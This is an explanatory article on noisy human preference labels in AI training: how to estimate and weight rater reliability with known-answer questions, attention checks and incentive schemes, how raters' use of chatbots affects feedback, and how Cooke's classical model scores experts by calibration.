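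Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in simulations where the true preference was a known set of weights on an answer's features. With correct labels, the learned weights pointed about 9 degrees away from the true ones. When the researchers reversed 10–40% of the labels at random, ordinary training was off by about 22 degrees. When the reversals depended on an irrelevant feature, it was off by 34 degrees. On those labels, their own method, which gives each comparison a reliability weight, had the lowest error of the methods they tested, but it was still off by 32 degrees.

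Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports what happened to a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, when random labels replaced some of the training labels:

| Share of random labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 100% | 53% |

The loss can be larger in the language model that people actually use. Luo and colleagues trained a small language model directly on about 20,000 comparisons and reversed some of the labels at random. An AI judge compared its answers with those of a model trained in the same way on the original labels. With 10% of labels reversed, the model won 46% of the time, and with 30% reversed it won only 35%. (Reversing 30% of labels does about as much damage as replacing 60% with random ones, since half of the random labels will be right.)

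Their reliability weights prevented this decline. The win rate was 53% with 10% of labels reversed and 55% with 30% reversed, even though the method flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels and at least half of its flags were mistaken. Luo and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how accurately anyone can tell from a single label whether it was reversed. For example, if one answer's score is 1 higher than the other's and the label was equally likely beforehand to be reversed or not, even someone who knew both scores would be wrong at least 27% of the time.

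Researchers have found many doubtful labels in real data too. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data against eight leading reward models. On about 26% of comparisons, fewer than half of the models agreed with the human label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used a different method and flagged 39% of the same dataset.

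Reward models make mistakes too, so these figures aren't error rates for the raters. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine a sample. Of the labels that all eight reward models and at least two of the three people rejected, the researchers attributed 64% to a clear mistake by the original rater. They also cleaned the data automatically and trained a Llama model on the result. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, it won or tied 77% of the time against a model trained on the original data. Anthropic's light vetting therefore probably did some harm, though the experiment didn't test whether choosing other raters would have avoided the problem.

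### Whether weighting raters produces a better model

Huang, Zong and colleagues tested this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), using only the helpfulness judgements from two public datasets of chatbot comparisons. The first, MultiPref, has 227 raters, including the experts and crowd workers discussed earlier. The second, a part of HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons with several labels each.

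They first ran Dawid and Skene's algorithm with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The algorithm gave each comparison a new label and each rater a reliability score. In training, they then gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51.

The reliability score is a rater's average accuracy across the three possible true labels, so random guessing would score about 0.33. The mean was 0.646 on MultiPref, where most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.617 on HelpSteer2, where scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. These scores partly reflect how raters use ties, since a rater who never marks a tie can't score above 0.67. Some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. One remedy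 is to pull such estimates towards the average for all raters, as *PEBS* (2026) does for differences in how raters use the scale.

The next table shows results for direct preference optimization, which does not use a reward model. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

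| Dataset | Model | Before training | Raters weighted equally | Raters weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

Huang and colleagues also tried two other training methods and two other measures of quality. Reliability weighting did better in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. The largest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly. On HelpSteer2, for example, ordinary SimPO training cut Llama's uncorrected win rate (not adjusted for length) from 32% to 12%. With reliability weighting, the win rate was 26%, still lower than before training.

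Most of the improvement seems to come from the new labels. For Llama on MultiPref, the new labels alone raised the win rate from 35.6% to 37.5%, while weighting comparisons without re-estimating their labels raised it only to 35.8%. But the new labels also changed which comparisons the model trained on, because the researchers left out ties. The algorithm labeled 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when raters were weighted equally. To check whether this filtering explained the gain, the researchers tried dropping the comparisons that raters had felt least sure about, which gave a win rate of 36.1%. That makes it less likely that filtering explains the whole gain, but dropping the most disputed comparisons would have been a closer test.

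The HelpSteer2 results are weaker evidence about individual people because the dataset doesn't identify its raters. The researchers treated everyone whose label appeared in the same position, such as first or second, as one rater. The "six raters" are therefore six positions, each of which may combine labels from many people.

Cao and colleagues also trained models on MultiPref, with a separate η for each of the 227 raters. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. But the same algorithm improved the Mistral model by 7 points when they trained it on a different dataset with no information about raters, where the algorithm treated every label as coming from one person. At least some of the benefit of such methods therefore comes from discounting odd labels, regardless of who gave them.

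Weighting people by reliability should help most when their reliability differs a lot. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) estimated each person's reliability while training a language model on labels from real crowd workers. They tested this on classification tasks, not comparisons of AI outputs. For one dataset, workers had marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and the researchers deliberately selected the 150 who agreed most with the answer key and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, reliability weighting raised the trained model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%.

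When they used several labels per comment, a majority vote gave 84.9%, Dawid and Skene's algorithm 91.6% and their own method 93.5%. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, weighting made almost no difference. A developer that has already screened its raters well should therefore expect a smaller gain than in the Wikipedia result, which came from raters of unusually mixed quality.

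*REALM* also reports simulations of questions with only two options, the format of most preference comparisons. The method ranked the raters correctly, but it gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a reliability of only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A developer could use such estimates to decide which raters to trust more, but not to report how accurate any of them is.

None of these methods can detect an error that nearly all raters make, because the labels contain no sign of it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes how to bring in outside knowledge by adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for how well raters are likely to judge a given comparison. Their labels then count for less where they lack the knowledge or time to judge well. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, this produced models that gave more weight to factual accuracy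 than existing methods did. To use this approach, the developer has to know where its raters tend to go wrong, which it can learn only by checking some of their labels against a different kind of evidence.

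## Choosing raters by questions with known answers

A developer can look for errors that raters share by asking them some questions it already knows the answers to. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) analysed 155 undergraduates' estimates of the prices of 80 household items. Every student tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with each other would not have revealed this, but anyone who knew a few of the real prices could measure each student's bias and correct the rest of their estimates.

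### Running a test

A developer can write the questions itself, take items that experts have already labelled, or deliberately spoil a good answer so that it knows which version is worse. *QAScore* (2022) used a similar method to check workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who rated computer-generated questions about a passage. Each batch contained 11 ordinary questions and 9 control items, some repeated and others deliberately bad. The researchers didn't need to know the right score for any item, because a careful worker should give a repeat about the same score as before and a bad version a lower one. Batches that passed these checks had usually taken workers longer than batches that failed. The drawback is that checking took up almost half of each batch.

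The developer can then use the questions in an entrance test, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or hide them among the ordinary items. An entrance test keeps out poor raters before they give any feedback, but people may try harder on the test than they do later on the job. Hidden questions measure how well raters do their ordinary work, including after they have become tired or bored.

Next the developer can set a pass mark and remove raters who fall below it, or keep everyone and give more weight to those with higher scores. In *SemStyle* (2018), a project on computer-written image captions, workers had to get at least 70% of the hidden questions right.

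A project can also pay workers by their score on control questions, whose answers are already known. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a scheme in which workers may skip questions. Each control question they answer correctly multiplies their pay, and each one they skip reduces it. The designers chose the formula so that workers earn most by answering honestly, including admitting when they don't know. In a later version, workers answer every question, see another worker's answers to the same questions, and may then change their own.

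### Attention checks and tests of judgement

Some known-answer questions test only whether a person is reading. A typical *attention check* is an ordinary-looking question with the added instruction "Please select the first option". A pharmacist and a layperson will both pass it if they are paying attention, so the developer has to ask about doses to find out which of them can recognize a dangerous one.

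Attention checks are still useful, because carelessness is common. Two researchers interviewed in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* consider careless people a bigger problem for online studies than bots. One of them, Sulik, partly blames frustrating and boring surveys.

A few raters deliberately give bad feedback. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) includes an interview with a contractor who has worked for several AI companies and either chooses answers at random or deliberately picks the worst one. If a rater who is normally right 90% of the time chooses at random on a fifth of the items, their accuracy falls to 82%. If they choose the answer they think is worse on that fifth, it falls to 74%. An honest rater who finds the work hard could also score 74%, so a developer that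 uses only questions of judgement can't tell the two apart. Adding some attention checks helps to separate people who need training from people who aren't trying, though it won't catch a saboteur who reads everything carefully.

### How many questions a test needs

Short tests often give the wrong result. If raters must get at least 8 out of 10 questions right, someone whose true accuracy is 70% will pass 38% of the time (a 23.3% chance of getting exactly 8 right, 12.1% for 9 and 2.8% for 10). The table compares this with a 40-question test with the same 80% pass mark.

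| True accuracy | Chance of at least 8 out of 10 | Chance of at least 32 out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 80% | 68% | 59% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

Raising the pass mark to 9 out of 10 cuts the 70%-accurate rater's chance of passing to 15%, but it gives the 90%-accurate rater a 26% chance of failing. Only a longer test reduces both kinds of mistake. Even a 40-question test does little to distinguish raters close to the mark, such as those with 78% and 82% accuracy, but confusing them does the developer less harm.

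The accuracy of the raters who pass also depends on who applied. If 20 out of 100 applicants are 90% accurate and the other 80 are 70% accurate, about 19 of the better group and 31 of the weaker group will pass the short test. Most of those hired will be weaker raters, even though each better applicant is more than twice as likely to pass. If the test has 40 questions, about 20 of the better group and 9 of the weaker group will pass.

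Known-answer questions take up time that raters could spend on target questions. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. Suppose that raters differ only in their bias, meaning how far they tend to guess too high or too low, and that each answers 100 questions, k of which have known answers. The developer estimates each rater's bias from those k questions, subtracts it from their other answers and averages the results. The expected squared error is proportional to:

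(1 + 1/k) / (100 − k)

Asking each person more known-answer questions gives a better estimate of their bias but leaves fewer answers to the target questions. The best number is 9, close to the square root of 100. The error is then 22% higher than if the developer had known everyone's bias in advance. With either 1 or 50, the error is about twice as high as with known biases. If raters also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to about 15.

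*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the square root as a rule of thumb. But Liu, Steyvers and Ihler meant the rule for getting the best combined answer from a group in which everybody stays, where errors in judging one person partly cancel out errors in judging others. A developer that follows the rule and then dismisses people on the basis of ten questions will make the mistakes in the table above.

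The developer needs fewer known answers if it also learns about raters from the target questions, as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does. In theory, with 10,000 target questions and 100 answers from each rater, one known-answer question per rater is enough if the developer has the right model of how raters make errors. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased raters but used a model that ignored bias, the method needed known answers for almost half the questions, and it still did worse than scoring raters on the known answers alone. A developer that suspects its raters share a bias therefore has a good reason to score them only on known answers.

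The researchers also tested their rule on real data. It worked well for 386 people's predictions of American football scores. For the household prices, the best number of known-answer questions was somewhat higher than the rule gave, but following the rule made the estimates only slightly worse.

A developer choosing whom to keep should also consider how sure it is of each person's score. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who each answered 10 control questions. A selection method that penalized uncertain scores picked fewer than 10 workers, and their combined labels were more accurate than those of larger groups that used the whole budget. The simulated workers were right only slightly more than half the time on average, so leaving most of them out was bound to help. With better workers, being so selective would help less.

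### Checking how carefully raters work

Two studies from 2025, by overlapping teams, apply these ideas to people who compare chatbot answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater as someone who judges a share s of the comparisons carefully and picks at random in the rest. The company can't observe s, so it has an expert label some of the same comparisons and counts how often the expert and the rater agree.

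Let p be the share of careful raters who would prefer answer A, and q the chance that the expert prefers it. Then:

P(rater and expert agree) = (1 + s × 4(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)) / 2

If p and q are both 95%, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and a rater who is careful on 80% of the comparisons agrees 82.4% of the time. The company needs about 110 comparisons to tell these two raters apart with a 10% risk of error in each direction. If p and q are both 60%, the agreement rates are 52% and 51.6%, and the company needs more than 100,000 comparisons.

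Real datasets fall between these extremes. The researchers calculated how many labels a company would have to check on four public datasets, assuming an ideal checker who knew exactly how careful raters would split on every comparison. On three of the datasets, the company would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. A weekly check on someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week could therefore mean examining several hundred of them. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, and it would still need some way to assess the experts.

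Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest showing raters some comparisons twice instead. If careful raters change their minds 5% of the time, a rater who is always careful will repeat their own label 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of the comparisons will repeat it 86% of the time. In their model, this gap is the same for close calls as for obvious ones. That seems optimistic, since careful people probably change their minds more often about close calls. The check also measures only care, not accuracy.

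### Paying raters to be careful

Raters can choose how much effort to put into being careful. Liu, Wang and colleagues study how a company should pay raters when it sees only the results of its checks. The company can offer a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, or pay that rises steadily with the score. They measure the company's loss compared with a case where it could observe effort directly. With n checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily, and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), with a fixed bonus. Going from 25 to 100 items would cut the loss to about 25% of its original size with steadily rising pay and about 42% with a fixed bonus.

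The bonus does worse because raters who are almost certain to pass can take less care and still expect the money. As the test becomes more precise, raters can safely work closer to the pass mark. If pay rises with every correct answer, taking less care always lowers what they can expect to earn.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a similar model to derive two rules for known-answer questions, which they call golden questions. The answers should be nearly certain, because otherwise a careful rater may fail by holding a reasonable minority view. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, so that raters treat them the same way.

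The researchers tested the second rule with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Each person chose the safer chatbot answer in each of nine pairs. They earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both golden questions right. For half of the participants, the golden questions were ordinary comparisons with very clear answers. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response to get the bonus. The researchers then measured everyone's accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

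| Type of golden question | Participants | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 45 | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 45 | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary comparisons work better for identifying good raters. The result points that way, but the sample is too small to settle it. The two gaps differ by about 4 points, and even if half of each group had missed a golden question, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points. The test also had only two questions, so someone who guessed had a 25% chance of getting both right. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether it made people more careful.

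### Where the answers come from

In the Prolific experiment, the correct answers to the two golden questions came from labels that people had given earlier. For both questions, a reward model put the chance that raters would prefer the "correct" response above 99.99%. Finding clear-cut questions this way takes little effort. The researchers tested the method on six public datasets, looking only at the tenth of comparisons the model was most certain about. In most of the datasets, the model matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time.

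However, a reward model can also assign high confidence to an error that the original raters shared. A new rater who notices the mistake will then fail the test and lose the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts review the candidate questions, which should help if the experts check the facts instead of recording their first preference.

*SemStyle* shows how an answer key can change over time. The researchers began with a small set of examples they had labelled themselves and considered clear. They revised or removed the few that workers kept getting wrong, then added questions on which three workers had all agreed, as the platform's documentation recommended. Workers could also challenge answers, and some succeeded.

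Letting workers challenge the answer key is a good way to find mistakes in it. The other two changes are riskier. A question that most workers get wrong may be badly written, but it may also be one of the few that reveal a shared error, so a developer should recheck the answer before deleting the question. Adding questions because workers agree on them makes the test measure agreement instead of accuracy, with all the weaknesses of an agreement filter.

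### Questions that are too easy or too familiar

Developers need questions whose answers are certain, so they tend to choose easy ones, which do little to separate good raters from average ones. Suppose a good rater gets 99% of the easy questions right and an average one gets 96%. With a pass mark of 9 out of 10, the good rater passes 99.6% of the time and the average one 94%. If they get 85% and 60% of harder questions right, and the pass mark is 8 out of 10, the good rater passes 82% of the time and the average one 17%.

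Easy questions can be enough to choose raters from a very mixed crowd. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, an easy question was much more informative about online workers than about academics. A developer choosing only among qualified professionals needs questions that some of them will get wrong.

Developers can use questions that are hard for raters but whose answers they are sure of. A developer might put a subtle mistake into a sound legal argument, or use a medical case in which later tests established the diagnosis. Such questions cost more to produce, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* points out that clients often turn to crowd work because correct answers are hard to get. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than the ones AI models make.

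Known-answer questions of any difficulty become less useful as workers learn to recognize them, which happens when a developer has only a few and keeps reusing them. *SemStyle* never showed the same one to a worker twice, which limited how much each person could do. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend having a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week and one in ten is a known-answer question, a hundred would last one week. A large project also has to assume that raters talk to each other, so it needs a steady supply of new questions.

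### Raters who use AI

Some raters hand the work to a chatbot. Cox interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. One of those projects may involve more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which employed two of those he interviewed, says its contracts forbid using AI and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to another document, people who review contractors' work should "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable.

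A high score on known-answer questions is no longer good evidence that a person did the work. If the answer is so clear that a reward model is almost certain of it, a good chatbot will probably get it right too. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, reports that AI agents his company ran through a survey scored at or above the human average on most measures of quality.

The developer hires people partly to notice what models get wrong, and raters who consult the same few models will share those models' mistakes. On factual questions, a chatbot's labels may be more accurate than the rater's own, but the developer could have asked a chatbot directly for far less money.

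It is hard to say how common this is because studies measure different things. Some look for software that completes a whole task without a person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and flagged 11–16% of those on Amazon Mechanical Turk as automated, but no more than 1% anywhere else. Most of the flagged responses looked like they came from older kinds of bots, not chatbots. As Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result.

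People who ask a chatbot for help seem to be much more common. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used AI although the researchers had asked them not to. It also reports that its own research group saw obviously AI-written text in up to 45% of submissions to some studies. Estimates based on detection software, workers' behaviour and workers' own reports also differ.

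Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. Researchers who see AI use as a problem were probably more likely to take part, which would inflate this figure, but others may have missed AI use in their data. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey itself.

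All these figures come from surveys and research tasks, mostly ones with written answers, and none measures AI use among people who compare chatbot answers for a living. AI use would be harder to detect among those raters. The researchers who noticed it relied mainly on writing style and on how quickly people finished. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used records of how 928 participants typed. A rater who only clicks on answer A or B writes nothing, so the developer has little besides timing to check.

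Most of the remedies try to make AI use less tempting. According to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, Prolific found that clear reminders of the rules can reduce AI-assisted answers by more than 60%. Velutharambath and colleagues are more doubtful about warnings, which may give people the idea of using AI. Of the 31 researchers in their survey who had taken precautions and still noticed AI use, 21 had warned workers and 19 had used attention checks. These figures leave out researchers who noticed no AI use, so they don't show that the precautions failed to reduce it.

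The guide also recommends short, engaging tasks. One contractor told Cox that they had lost their job for using AI, and said they had needed "a little boost" and "felt no joy in the work". Some researchers have moved to small in-house teams whose work they can check regularly. That is practical for a few thousand labels, but much less so for a project with 10,000 raters.

The guide also suggests using tasks that current AI systems can't do. For AI feedback, a developer could choose known-answer questions that leading models get wrong and a competent specialist gets right. A rater who copies a chatbot would then tend to repeat its mistakes. The developer would have to replace these questions with each new generation of models, and suitable questions will become harder to find as the models improve.

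## Weighting experts by calibration questions: Cooke's classical model

Most tests with known-answer questions count how many answers a rater gets right. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors need their experts to say how unsure they are, which is harder. A serious failure may be so rare that there are few records of it, and a single best guess doesn't show how much worse things could be.

*Structured expert elicitation* is a documented procedure for getting experts' judgements as probabilities. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 1975 made the first attempt to standardize the use of expert judgement. The commission found that experts differed widely, which raised the question of whom to believe. Elicitation suits quantities that someone could measure in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is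 to humans.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method that tests experts first. He and two colleagues proposed its scores in 1988, and the method is now called the *classical model*. Analysts have used it to study food-borne disease, aviation safety and melting ice sheets, and it informed decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

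### Three numbers for every question

Each expert answers two sets of questions in the same format: the target questions and what Cooke calls *seed* or *calibration* questions, which come from the same field and have answers that are known or soon will be. Experts shouldn't be able to look up the answers to the seed questions. Ideally, nobody knows those answers when the experts respond, but they will be published soon afterward.

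For every question, the expert gives three numbers, known as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. One seed question in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. An expert who answers 50, 150 and 600 sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 50, a 50% chance that it is below 150 and a 95% chance that it is below 600. The true number was 200, which is between this expert's second and third numbers.

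### The calibration score

The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true value will fall in the lowest interval 5% of the time, in each of the two middle ones 45% of the time, and in the highest 5% of the time. On 20 seed questions, the expected counts are therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1. The *calibration score*, which newer papers call statistical accuracy, measures how well the actual counts fit this pattern:

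D = 2N × [s1 ln(s1/0.05) + s2 ln(s2/0.45) + s3 ln(s3/0.45) + s4 ln(s4/0.05)]

N is the number of seed questions, and s1 to s4 are the shares of true values that fell in each interval. D is 0 if the shares are exactly as expected and grows as they move away from that. The score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a D at least this large by chance. This is a *p-value*, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

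Suppose an expert's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Each share is 0.25, so:

D = 40 × [0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45)] = 40 × (0.805 − 0.294) ≈ 20.4

An expert whose probabilities were right would get a D this large only about 14 times in 100,000, so the calibration score is 0.00014. This expert's ranges should have contained the true value 90% of the time but did so only half the time.

The next table gives the scores for some other patterns on 20 questions.

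| Pattern | Counts in the four intervals | True values outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranges slightly too narrow | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Ranges too narrow | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.105 |
| Ranges much too narrow | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.006 |
| Ranges far too narrow | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.00014 |
| Ranges too wide | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
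| Estimates too low | 0, 4, 12, 4 | 4 | 0.009 |

The score drops slowly at first and then very fast. It also penalizes estimates that lean in one direction. The expert whose estimates are too low misses the 90% range just as often as the one whose ranges are slightly too narrow, but scores far worse. A panel whose members all guess too low, like the students who estimated household prices, would therefore score badly even if they all agreed.

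The score doesn't measure how close the middle number is to the truth. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) describe two imaginary experts who give the same answers to ten questions, except that one gets the middle number exactly right on four. A true value equal to the middle number counts as falling below it, so the more accurate expert has too many values in one interval and scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences when both scores are well above 0.05. Most studies use only about ten seed questions, which is enough to identify very poor experts but not to rank the good ones.

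### The information score and the weights

An expert could get a decent calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. Cooke's second score, the *information score*, rewards experts for concentrating their probability on fewer values. The analyst first sets a background range for each question, usually one just wide enough to include every expert's numbers and the true value, plus 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over this range:

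Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r4)

Here r1 to r4 are the shares of the background range that the expert's four intervals take up. If the question asks for a percentage and the background range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 has intervals that take up 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of it, and scores 1.15. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The score depends on more than width. Hanea and Nane point out that an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because this expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

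The analyst averages the information score over the seed questions and multiplies it by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is their share of the total. For example, three experts might get these results:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 74% |
| B | 0.105 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 26% |
| C | 0.00014 | 2.30 | 0.0003 | 0.07% |

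Expert C is four times as informative as A but gets almost no weight. In real panels, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

The method also gives a weight of zero to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. With the cut-off, experts who answer many questions can expect the highest score if they state the probabilities they really believe. But the theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Cooke (2008) recalls in *Response to discussants* that in the early days "we did not really know what to do with the significance level", meaning the cut-off. Cooke (2022) lists three options in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. The analyst can use whichever cut-off gives the combined answer the best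 score on the seed questions, fix it at a value such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that no expert is excluded. The first option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

In a common variant, the analyst uses each expert's information score for each question instead of their average across questions. An expert who gives an unusually wide range on one target question then gets less weight on that question, so experts can signal which questions they know less about.

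The analyst combines the answers by averaging the experts' probabilities, not their three numbers. Suppose one expert is 90% sure a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their numbers gives a range from 5 to 6, where both experts think the value is very unlikely to be. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities. In the salmonella example, the average of the 48 experts' middle numbers was 533, but the middle number from their averaged probabilities was close to the true value of 200.

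Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a study of the Great Lakes. Nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species brought by ships had done to fishing and water supplies. Some target questions asked what catches would have been if the species had never arrived, which nobody can observe. The 13 seed questions asked about figures for 2006 that government agencies hadn't yet published. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in a hundred million, and the expert with the highest information score had the worst calibration. One expert got 65% of the weight, another got 35%, and the other seven got none.

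The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93 on the seed questions, compared with 0.04 for the equal-weight combination. On the target questions, the two combinations gave similar middle estimates, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

### How well the weights predict new answers

The 0.93 is inflated because it comes from an *in-sample* test, in which the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test the combination. An *out-of-sample* test uses questions that played no part in choosing or weighting the experts.

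*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports both kinds of test on 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Panels had 4 to 21 experts, and most studies used ten seed questions. The clients included the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Only 87 of about 320 experts (27%) had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling an expert statistically accurate. About a third scored below 0.0001. These experts had established reputations, so credentials didn't guarantee that they could state uncertainty well. An expert with good estimates will still score low if their ranges are too narrow, so a low score doesn't mean that the expert knew little about the subject.

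In-sample, the weighted combination had a higher product of calibration and information than the equally weighted one in 32 of the 33 studies. The out-of-sample test was harder to design, because analysts almost never learn the answers to the target questions. Colson and Cooke therefore split the seed questions, using about 80% to set the weights and the rest to test the result. They averaged the results over all possible splits. With ten seed questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights.

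Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no real difference, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 0.001. But the performance-weighted combination typically scored only 1.4 times as high as the equally weighted one, compared with 3.4 times in-sample. When Colson and Cooke averaged over all possible split sizes, including those that used only one or two questions to set the weights, performance weights did better in 23 studies.

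The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted combination was about twice as informative as the equal one, but its calibration score was about a quarter lower. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found the same pattern when they extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts. Performance weights did better overall in 42 studies, but their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both scores are good, since perfectly accurate probabilities would average about 0.5. Whether performance weights are better depends on how much the user values a narrower range. Someone planning flood defences might reasonably prefer the wider range with slightly better calibration.

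Weighting helped most when a panel had at least one very good expert. In the 49 studies, the weighted combination scored about 2.1 times as high as the equal-weight one if the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high otherwise. The number of experts and the number of seed questions mattered less.

Some clients want only a best estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to get one from the same experts. The simple average of the experts' medians typically missed the truth by 1.46 times as much as the median of their equally weighted combined probabilities, and by 1.65 times as much as the median of their performance-weighted combination. The equally weighted median's error was therefore about 1.13 times that of the performance-weighted median, so most of the improvement came from asking about uncertainty and combining the probabilities properly, and weighting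 added comparatively little. Weighting may have helped even less than this suggests, because the questions used to test the estimates had also set the weights. In an earlier out-of-sample analysis of 62 studies, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted estimate was the closer one 74% of the time.

### Testing whether the differences between experts are luck

If experts' scores differ only because of luck, tiredness or the choice of seed questions, weighting them is pointless. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the panels:

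1. Take a panel of, say, 15 experts who each answered ten seed questions.
2. Build an artificial expert by picking one of the 15 answers to each question at random.
3. Build a second artificial expert from the remaining answers, and continue until there are 15.
4. Score the artificial experts, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

Scrambling keeps every answer but shuffles which expert gave it. A panel with one careful expert and several overconfident ones becomes a panel of similar, mostly poor experts. Because the calibration score falls so steeply, their average score is usually lower than the original panel's. If the real experts do not differ in lasting ways, scrambling should make no difference on average.

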